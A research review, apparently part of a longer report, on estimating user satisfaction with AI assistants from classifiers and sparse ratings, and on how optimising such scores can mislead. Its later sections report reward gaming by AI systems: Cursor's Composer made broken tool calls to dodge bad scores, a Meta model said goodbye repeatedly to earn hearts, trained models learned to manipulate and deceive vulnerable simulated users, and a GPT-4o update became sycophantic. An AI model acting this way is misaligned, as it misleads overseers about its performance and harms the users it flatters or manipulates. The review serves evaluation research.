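Suppose that 200 randomly chosen users rate their conversations and 40 of them are dissatisfied. Even with unlimited logs, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about ±7.8 points. The 200 ratings alone give a margin of ±5.5 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the classifier. At a true rate of 20%, a classifier with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 0.89 for each to make the correction worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on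 another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The correction is more useful when a company has ratings from one period and wants to estimate the rate in later ones. It works even if the share of dissatisfied users changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because an evaluator normally uses the same judge and prompt throughout. For satisfaction, keeping the judge and prompt the same isn't enough, because sensitivity also depends on how openly users express dissatisfaction.

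### Error rates that differ between versions

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when evaluators apply one correction to two models. He summarises a judge's quality as

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

which is 0 for random labels and 1 for perfect ones. $J$ is also the denominator of the correction, so dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch between the models. In his simulations, the second model was truly 5 points better. When $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, using the same correction for both gave a more biased comparison than making no correction.

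He found a similar problem with real answers to biology questions. One judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Applying the same correction to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse one was better. These judges assessed correctness, but the arithmetic is the same for satisfaction.

Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each version and checking whether the two values differ. This requires many ratings. If 200 users rate each version and 40 of them are dissatisfied, the difference in sensitivity between versions has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. A drop in sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.50, which was enough to create the false improvement in the example, could easily go unnoticed.

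### Combining a few ratings with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to assume stable error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for studies with a small set of true labels and a much larger set of predictions, and it makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. For satisfaction, the estimate is

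$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{rated}}$ is the average of the users' ratings, and $\bar{f}$ is the classifier's average score on either the unrated or the rated conversations. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count, and they have no effect when $\lambda = 0$.

The version with terser users has a true DSAT rate of 20%. Suppose 200 randomly chosen users rate it and 19% are dissatisfied. The classifier flags 17% of their conversations and 18% of the unrated ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 19% + (18% − 17%) = 20%. The classifier misses half of the dissatisfied users in both groups, so subtracting one average from the other cancels its bias. The remaining one-point difference is a sign that the 200 raters happened to be slightly happier than everyone else.

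As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even when the predictions are biased. This holds under the following conditions:

- **Random sampling.** The rated and unrated conversations must be random samples from the same group. If users decide for themselves whether to rate, the method corrects only for differences that the classifier detects.
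- **Ratings of each version.** A comparison needs new ratings of both versions, because the method learns the classifier's bias from them.
- **Separate training data.** The classifier must not have learned from the ratings used in the estimate. If there are too few ratings to set some aside, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer an alternative that trains several models and corrects each one with ratings it hasn't seen.

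The confidence interval also needs a reasonably large number of ratings. *PPI++* (2023) adds a way to choose $\lambda$ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. If unrated conversations greatly outnumber rated ones, the width is approximately

$$\text{width from ratings alone} \times \sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. With a correlation of 0.36, the interval is 7% narrower, which is as good as having 15% more ratings. Narrowing it by 40% takes a correlation of 0.8. A weak classifier therefore does no harm when used this way, but it doesn't help much either.

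### PULSE: ratings of a coding agent

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* applies prediction-powered inference to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in a framework called PULSE. Whenever the agent stopped working, users saw a prompt in the chat to rate it from one to five stars. The researchers averaged the ratings within each session. Their data cover more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, but only about 5% had a rating. The 1,747 rated sessions averaged 4.07 stars.

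The researchers trained models to predict ratings from 15 features. GPT-5-mini read the user's messages to identify their sentiment, the type of task, and signs of seven failings, such as misunderstanding the request or leaving the work unfinished. The other features were the number of messages and five actions in git, a tool for tracking and sharing code changes. For comparison, three LLM judges read the full session and predicted the rating directly.

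| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude 4, as judge | 2.04 | 0.23 |
| o3, as judge | 2.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge | 2.52 | 0.14 |

The trained models have much smaller errors than the judges, mainly because they learned how generously these users rate. The judges' ratings were too low, and o3 rarely gave a 5. The published figures imply that always predicting 4.07 would give an error of at most about 1.5, which is lower than any judge's error and almost as low as the trained models'. Logistic regression's correlation is only slightly higher than Claude 4's.

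Sentiment and pushing code (uploading changes to a shared copy) were the most useful features. The researchers also read 20 low-rated sessions and found that users often became frustrated after repeated failures, such as missing software or failed tests. In those sessions, the agent's errors caused the negative messages.

### How much precision PULSE gained

The researchers ran A/B tests, randomly assigning each new conversation to one version of the agent. They compared language models, tested whether showing users the agent's plan helped, and varied how soon the agent summarised older messages to save memory. The table gives the change in satisfaction in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

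| Change | 150 ratings per version | With random forest predictions | Interval narrower, random forest | Interval narrower, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% | 5.5% |
| No plan to visible plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% | 4.2% |
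| Memory setting | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The paper reports that predictions narrowed the intervals by nearly 40% on average, far more than the random forest's accuracy can explain. Its correlation of 0.29 should narrow an interval by about 4%, and a reduction of 61.5% would need a correlation above 0.9. Logistic regression's correlation is only slightly lower, and its gains of 3% to 6% are close to what the formula predicts.

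The most likely explanation is that the forest was trained on some of the same ratings that the researchers then combined with its predictions. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, so its scores would match the ratings much more closely for those sessions than for new ones. The calculation would then greatly overestimate the forest's accuracy, and $\bar{f}_{\text{rated}}$ would no longer show its bias. With $\lambda = 1$, the two averages for rated sessions would nearly cancel, so the estimate would be close to the forest's uncorrected average for the unrated sessions. Cross-prediction would avoid this problem.

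The advantage of Claude 4 over Claude 3.7 and the benefit of showing a plan both depend on the narrower intervals, so they are doubtful until someone repeats the analysis with separate training data. Users' preference for Claude 4 over GPT-5 is better supported because it is significant on the ratings alone.

The GPT-5 test also shows how a classifier based on users' messages could rank two versions wrongly. Rated sessions averaged 13.5 user messages with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude 4. Fewer GPT-5 sessions had signs of misunderstood requests (18% against 28%) or unfinished work (35% against 46%). GPT-5 therefore looked better by these measures, but users rated it lower. The researchers suggest that people gave up on it earlier, which fits the drop in the share of sessions with a code push, from 61% to 45%. However, fewer messages don't always mean that users have given up. In the paper's feature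 comparison, users also sent fewer messages when they could see the plan, and they rated those sessions slightly higher.

### Benchmarks and users' ratings

The researchers compared the ratings with results on seven benchmarks, each matched to a similar kind of work in OpenHands. When Claude 4 replaced Claude 3.7, the changes in ratings and benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.66. The results for replacing Claude 4 with GPT-5 were less consistent:

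| Type of work | Change in users' ratings | Change in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing continuous integration (automatic checks on new code) | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

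GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude 4 for four of the seven types of work. A developer who chose by benchmark alone would probably have picked the model that users liked less overall.

The paper describes the two sets of changes as negatively correlated, giving the correlation as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the figures in the table have a correlation of about +0.30. Some types of work had as few as 35 ratings. The margin of error was about ±6% with 150 ratings per version, so it would be about ±13% with 35. Only the results for continuous integration and for writing code from scratch are clearly larger than that.

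### CUPED and BoRP's A/B tests

A developer can also make an A/B test more precise by using what happened before it began. Some users always get higher satisfaction scores than others, and by chance more of them may end up with one version. CUPED (controlled experiments using pre-experiment data) adjusts for this with

$$Y_i^{\text{adj}} = Y_i - \theta\,(X_i - \bar{X}), \qquad \theta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)},$$

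where $Y_i$ is user $i$'s average score during the test, $X_i$ is their average score beforehand, and $\bar{X}$ is the average of $X_i$ over all users. Suppose a user scored 3.0 before the test, when the average was 3.6, and scores 3.3 during it. With $\theta = 0.2$, the adjusted score is 3.3 − 0.2 × (3.0 − 3.6) = 3.42. The new version cannot have affected scores from before the test, and random assignment makes $\bar{X}$ the same for both groups on average, so the adjustment doesn't bias the comparison. It multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$.

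In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues used BoRP's scores in this way for 2,300 active users of Alibaba's assistant. The correlation between earlier scores and scores during the experiment was 0.212, which reduces the variance by $0.212^2$, or 4.5%. To detect an improvement of 0.2%, a test would need about 225,000 users instead of 235,000. This reduction takes almost no extra work if the company already scores every conversation, but it would shorten a three-week test by only about a day.

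CUPED reduces the noise in BoRP's scores but doesn't correct their bias. If a new version made users stop complaining without making them happier, BoRP might score it higher, and CUPED would only make the developer more confident in an improvement that isn't real. Prediction-powered inference could reveal the mistake, because it requires some users of the new version to rate that version.

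## Reliability in new settings and under optimisation

A satisfaction classifier's measured accuracy applies to conversations like those it was tested on. It may not hold if the conversations change because the product gains new users, takes on new tasks or runs on a new model. It may also stop holding if the developer uses the classifier's score to select or train the assistant, because answers may then come to score well whether or not they satisfy users.

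### Tests with more dissatisfied users

Most test data come from satisfied users, and the MultiWOZ test set has only 40 turns labelled as dissatisfied (DSAT). In CAUSE, a chapter of his thesis, Abolghasemi asks whether classifiers would do as well if more users were dissatisfied. His "counterfactuals" are the dialogues described earlier, in which GPT-4 rewrote the last answer to reverse its label. He kept only those in which annotators confirmed the reversal, which left 543 for MultiWOZ, including 524 labelled DSAT.

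He compared BERT and ASAP, both trained on thousands of labelled turns, with two small open language models, Zephyr and Mistral, whose prompts contained only two examples. The table gives macro-F1 percentages on MultiWOZ.

| Model | Original test | Counterfactuals | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 48.8 | 3.4 | 37.3 |
| ASAP | 72.1 | 4.2 | 42.2 |
| Zephyr | 48.2 | 65.7 | 79.5 |
| Mistral | 50.6 | 58.6 | 80.4 |

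Abolghasemi concludes that the prompted models are more robust to a rise in dissatisfaction, and attributes the trained models' failure to too few examples of dissatisfaction in the training data. Repeating those examples 10 or 20 times in training helped little. ASAP's score on the combined test rose from 42.2 to 46.5 at best.

BERT had already failed on the original test. Its 95.3% accuracy exactly matched the share of satisfied turns, so it must have labelled every turn SAT.

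ASAP's collapse is harder to explain by the mix of labels. A different mix changes accuracy, precision and F1, but it should leave DSAT recall about the same, because DSAT recall depends only on the DSAT turns. The published accuracy and average recall imply the following counts.

| Model | Original DSAT turns caught | GPT-4's DSAT turns caught | Original SAT turns wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
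| ASAP | 19 of 40 (48%) | 14 of 524 (3%) | 22 of 811 (3%) |
| Zephyr | 15 of 40 (38%) | 465 of 524 (89%) | 198 of 811 (24%) |
| Mistral | 12 of 40 (30%) | 429 of 524 (82%) | 141 of 811 (17%) |

ASAP missed almost all of GPT-4's bad answers, although it had caught nearly half of the original bad answers. This is probably because each of GPT-4's bad answers follows a dialogue that was going well, and ASAP relies heavily on dialogue history. Of the dialogues it judged correctly in at least one version, it judged both versions correctly in less than 2%, compared with 73% for Zephyr. ASAP therefore gave nearly the same verdict whatever the last answer was.

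Zephyr and Mistral recognised GPT-4's bad answers much more easily than the original ones. Abolghasemi told GPT-4 to write answers in which the system fails to understand or fulfil the request, and his prompt for Zephyr and Mistral defines "dissatisfied" in almost the same words. On the original answers, both models caught fewer DSAT turns than ASAP and raised many more false alarms. CAUSE is therefore good evidence that a trained classifier's predictions can depend little on the answer it scores, but weaker evidence that prompted models would do better than trained ones if real users became less satisfied.

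### Other tasks and languages

Sun and colleagues, who created the USS dataset, trained classifiers on one of its English collections and tested them on the others. They measured average recall over the five ratings, for which guessing gives 0.20. BERT averaged 0.25 on the collection it was trained on and 0.23 on the rest, so its advantage over guessing fell from 0.05 to 0.03. Transfer was best between SGD and MultiWOZ, which both cover bookings. Rubrics have the same problem, since Copilot's rubric worked worse on hotel bookings than one learned from those bookings.

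Moving a classifier from research data to a real service can be just as hard, as Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found with an emotion model trained on academic dialogues.

There is less evidence on transfer to new languages. Sun and colleagues left their Chinese collection out of the transfer test, and CAUSE is in English only. *Towards Multilingual Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) describes extending an evaluator to new languages by training it on machine translations of English dialogues. Its test labels measure quality (whether answers are understandable and sensible) rather than user satisfaction.

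Translating English complaints into Japanese also can't show how often dissatisfied Japanese users complain, or whether they thank an assistant that has failed them. If users in one country complain less openly, the classifier's sensitivity is lower there, which affects estimated rates in the same way as the terser users in the previous section. A company that compared countries by their scores could mistake differences in politeness for differences in satisfaction. To rule this out, it would need ratings from users in each country, and even those would reflect local rating habits.

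### Long agent sessions

Coding agents take many steps between user messages. A session may contain tens of thousands of tokens of the agent's work but only a few instructions, so a reply-aware classifier has few user replies from which to estimate satisfaction.

The rated sessions available for training also tend to come from more talkative users. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, a randomly chosen rated session had more user messages than an unrated one about two times in three. The other features differed little between the two groups, and the researchers infer that users who don't leave ratings probably run into similar problems. Even so, a classifier may be less reliable for these users, because its most useful features include the sentiment of users' messages and they tend to write fewer of them.

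A classifier could instead judge the agent's work directly. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* tests this with critics, models that predict from the record of a session whether the agent succeeded. The researchers divided about 38,000 real conversations into 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared itself finished. They measured success by code survival, the share of the agent's lines still present in the final version that developers accepted. They could calculate it for only 4% of segments.

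Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where automatic tests decide success and no user takes part, did no better than guessing on outcomes from real sessions, with an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48. On benchmarks, faults such as insufficient testing or an incomplete solution lowered the success rate by 15 to 21 percentage points, but in real sessions the effects were smaller and less consistent. One of the clearer signs in real sessions was a user asking the agent to undo or remove something, which made success, as measured by code survival, 13 points less likely. Code survival isn't satisfaction, since a user can keep code they dislike. Still, these results suggest that a classifier validated on work without users needs to be tested again once users are involved.

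In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. They expect feedback to become rarer as tasks grow longer, but also clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. They are still adapting their method to this expected change.

### The argument that optimisation breaks the score

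A classifier can also lose its validity because of how the developer uses it. The argument has three premises:

1. The score rests on cues that tend to go with satisfaction.
2. An assistant can produce some of these cues without serving the user.
3. Selecting or training on the score favours answers that produce the cues, by whatever means.

If all three hold, the score will rise faster than satisfaction does. They don't imply that users will be worse off. Suppose that the scores of possible answers and users' satisfaction with them follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$, and measure both in standard deviations. If a developer generates $n$ answers and always picks the one with the highest score, the expected gains are

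$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = m_n, \qquad \Delta_{\text{satisfaction}} = r\, m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ random draws. For 20 answers, $m_n$ is 1.87. With a correlation of 0.36, the score would rise by 1.87 standard deviations and satisfaction by 0.67. The developer would greatly overestimate the improvement, but users would still benefit.

Optimising for a cue does harm only if producing the cue makes answers worse for the user, or if optimisation leads to answers so unlike the old ones that the cue no longer correlates with satisfaction. Whether either happens is an empirical question and seems to depend on the cue.

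The premise about cues is true almost by definition of reply-aware classifiers, which infer satisfaction from users' reactions. A developer who wants to optimise the score must therefore either train a reply-blind model to forecast those reactions or release each version and learn from the reactions that follow, and researchers and companies have tried both.

### Steering a chatbot towards long or joyful replies

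Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that the public BlenderBot had sent to users. They labelled each message by what the user did next, such as replying at all, writing at least 20 words, or writing at least five words in a joyful tone. For each cue, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the bot's message, without seeing the user's reply. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate answers to a message and picked the one with the highest classifier score.

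Crowdworkers compared the chosen answers with BlenderBot's usual ones, and GPT-3.5 checked the answers for unwanted behaviour. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen answers won minus the percentage they lost.

| Cue | Lead over usual answers | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off topic | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual answers) | – | 17% | 9% | 11.5% | 32.5% |
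| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 15% | 46% |
| At least 5 words | +5 | 19% | 9.5% | 13% | 56% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 12% | 49% |

The results of selecting for any reply support the argument. The average predicted chance of a reply rose from 96% to nearly 100%, but crowdworkers liked the answers no better, and more of the answers were controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have provoked users into writing one more message. Crowdworkers most clearly preferred the answers selected for long replies, though these showed some signs of a less friendly tone. Selecting for joyful replies improved the answers and halved the share of controversial ones.

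With 200 answers per row, differences of less than about six to eight points could be due to chance. The drop in controversial answers under the joyful cue is clearly larger than that, the rise under "any reply" is borderline, and the changes in unfriendliness are small enough to be chance. The researchers warn that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that users want to discuss.

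Pang and colleagues took their training data from a deployed chatbot but never released the steered version, so the experiment doesn't show whether its answers would have drawn longer or happier replies from users. The crowdworkers' preferences are third-party labels. Each classifier also predicts a single cue, and a satisfaction classifier that combines many cues might be harder to score well on by accident.

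### Training for hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, went further by testing the optimised models on users of Meta AI. Users can attach a heart to an answer, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a classifier to predict hearts from the conversation and the answer, without the user's reply. A heart is closer to a thumbs-up than to a cue such as rephrasing, though they call it an implicit signal.

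Before any optimisation, the classifier predicted average differences between chatbot versions very well. Han and colleagues took ten versions, none trained to earn hearts, and compared each one's average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts with its change in hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. This result doesn't show that the classifier could predict which individual answers would earn hearts.

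The score then served as one of three rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The other two came from models of helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the old logs, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The classifier learned to use goodbyes as a cue, and since the assistant could easily say goodbye at any point, training made goodbyes more common. The model trained with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who weren't leaving.

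The classifier still predicted hearts, though. Its scores rose, and hearts rose with them, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts. But the relation between hearts and helpfulness had changed, and a team that checked the classifier only against new hearts would have found nothing wrong with it. The fall in helpfulness is an estimate from a model trained on annotators' preferences, and users may not have found the answers 16% less helpful.

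### Learning from users after each release

Cursor trains Composer on real users' reactions instead of predicted ones, with a new version as often as every five hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, users in an A/B test sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and 2.3% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code. They report no margins of error, and the new version was also 10% faster, which may have pleased users by itself.

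Composer also learned to exploit gaps in how Cursor collected the feedback. Cursor had been discarding cases in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing what it counted.

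These cases show a risk for any classifier that treats silence as harmless. If only complaints lower the score, an assistant can raise it by making it harder for users to complain, as well as by giving them fewer reasons to.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, because people who rely on a tool for work notice when it stops doing that work. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That follows, but it is disputed whether the reward does capture what users want.

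Users may also fail to notice that a model is manipulating them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does. If 2% of real users were affected, a random sample of 200 would include only about four of them, and they might well give good ratings because the model learned to manipulate users to get good ratings.

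### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the model's main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

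The thumbs ratings were explicit feedback, so this was not a failure of a classifier that infers satisfaction from logs. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. The company names several changes that may have contributed, including better use of memory, and has published no test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

The episode still bears on log classifiers because of how the update passed review. Offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Thumbs ratings were among the measures used in both training and the A/B test, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in both. A classifier that looks for thanks and warmth would probably have scored the update highly too. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much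 focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that users approve of at first and regret later, but OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

### Safeguards

One reply to the argument is to use DSAT scores only for finding faults. If staff read the flagged conversations and fix the faults they find, nothing trains the assistant to avoid flags, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes of reading. None of the experiments above tests this approach. It also stops working once a company picks the version of the assistant with the fewest flags, because the company is then selecting on the score. For finding faults, a classifier that sees the user's reply is better suited than one that forecasts the user's reaction. When Pang and colleagues tried to predict whether a bot's message would draw anger or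 disgust, their model was right only about 55% of the time on balanced data.

Another safeguard is to keep some real ratings out of training and use them to check the classifier's scores. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* does something similar with its ratings of each version, but it compared finished agents that hadn't been trained to raise the predicted rating, so it didn't test the safeguard under optimisation. Meta's and OpenAI's experience also suggests that the safeguard has a limit, because real users gave more hearts to the model that kept saying goodbye and liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. Held-out ratings can show that a classifier no longer agrees with users, but detecting that users approve of something bad for them would take other evidence, perhaps later reports from the same users.

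Teams can also revalidate the classifier after each release. Han and colleagues' ten versions are the closest thing to a test, and they suggest that a classifier can stay accurate for averages through ordinary updates, but they provide little evidence about versions trained on the score. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* used one prediction model for all its A/B tests, on the grounds that the users and most of the agent stayed the same. Yet the number of user messages, one of the model's inputs, fell sharply with GPT-5. In the work on critics, those trained on success labels alone could also overfit to the language model behind the agent. Cursor releases up to five versions a day, so collecting enough new ratings for each one would be impractical, and the company relies on automatic tests to catch worse versions.

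Combining several cues has the most direct support. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, requiring a joyful tone as well as a reply of at least five words cut controversial answers from 19% to 8.5% and raised the lead over the usual answers from 5 to 9.5 points. Han and colleagues combined hearts with helpfulness and safety and saw no repeated goodbyes at the smaller weight, though "bye" still became nearly three times as common. They suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only when an answer is also very helpful.

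Combining cues protects users only if an answer can't produce all of them without helping the user. Flattery may produce thanks, joy and a long conversation together. It is less able to influence whether an edit stays in the code, but Composer got around that measure too by asking clarifying questions.
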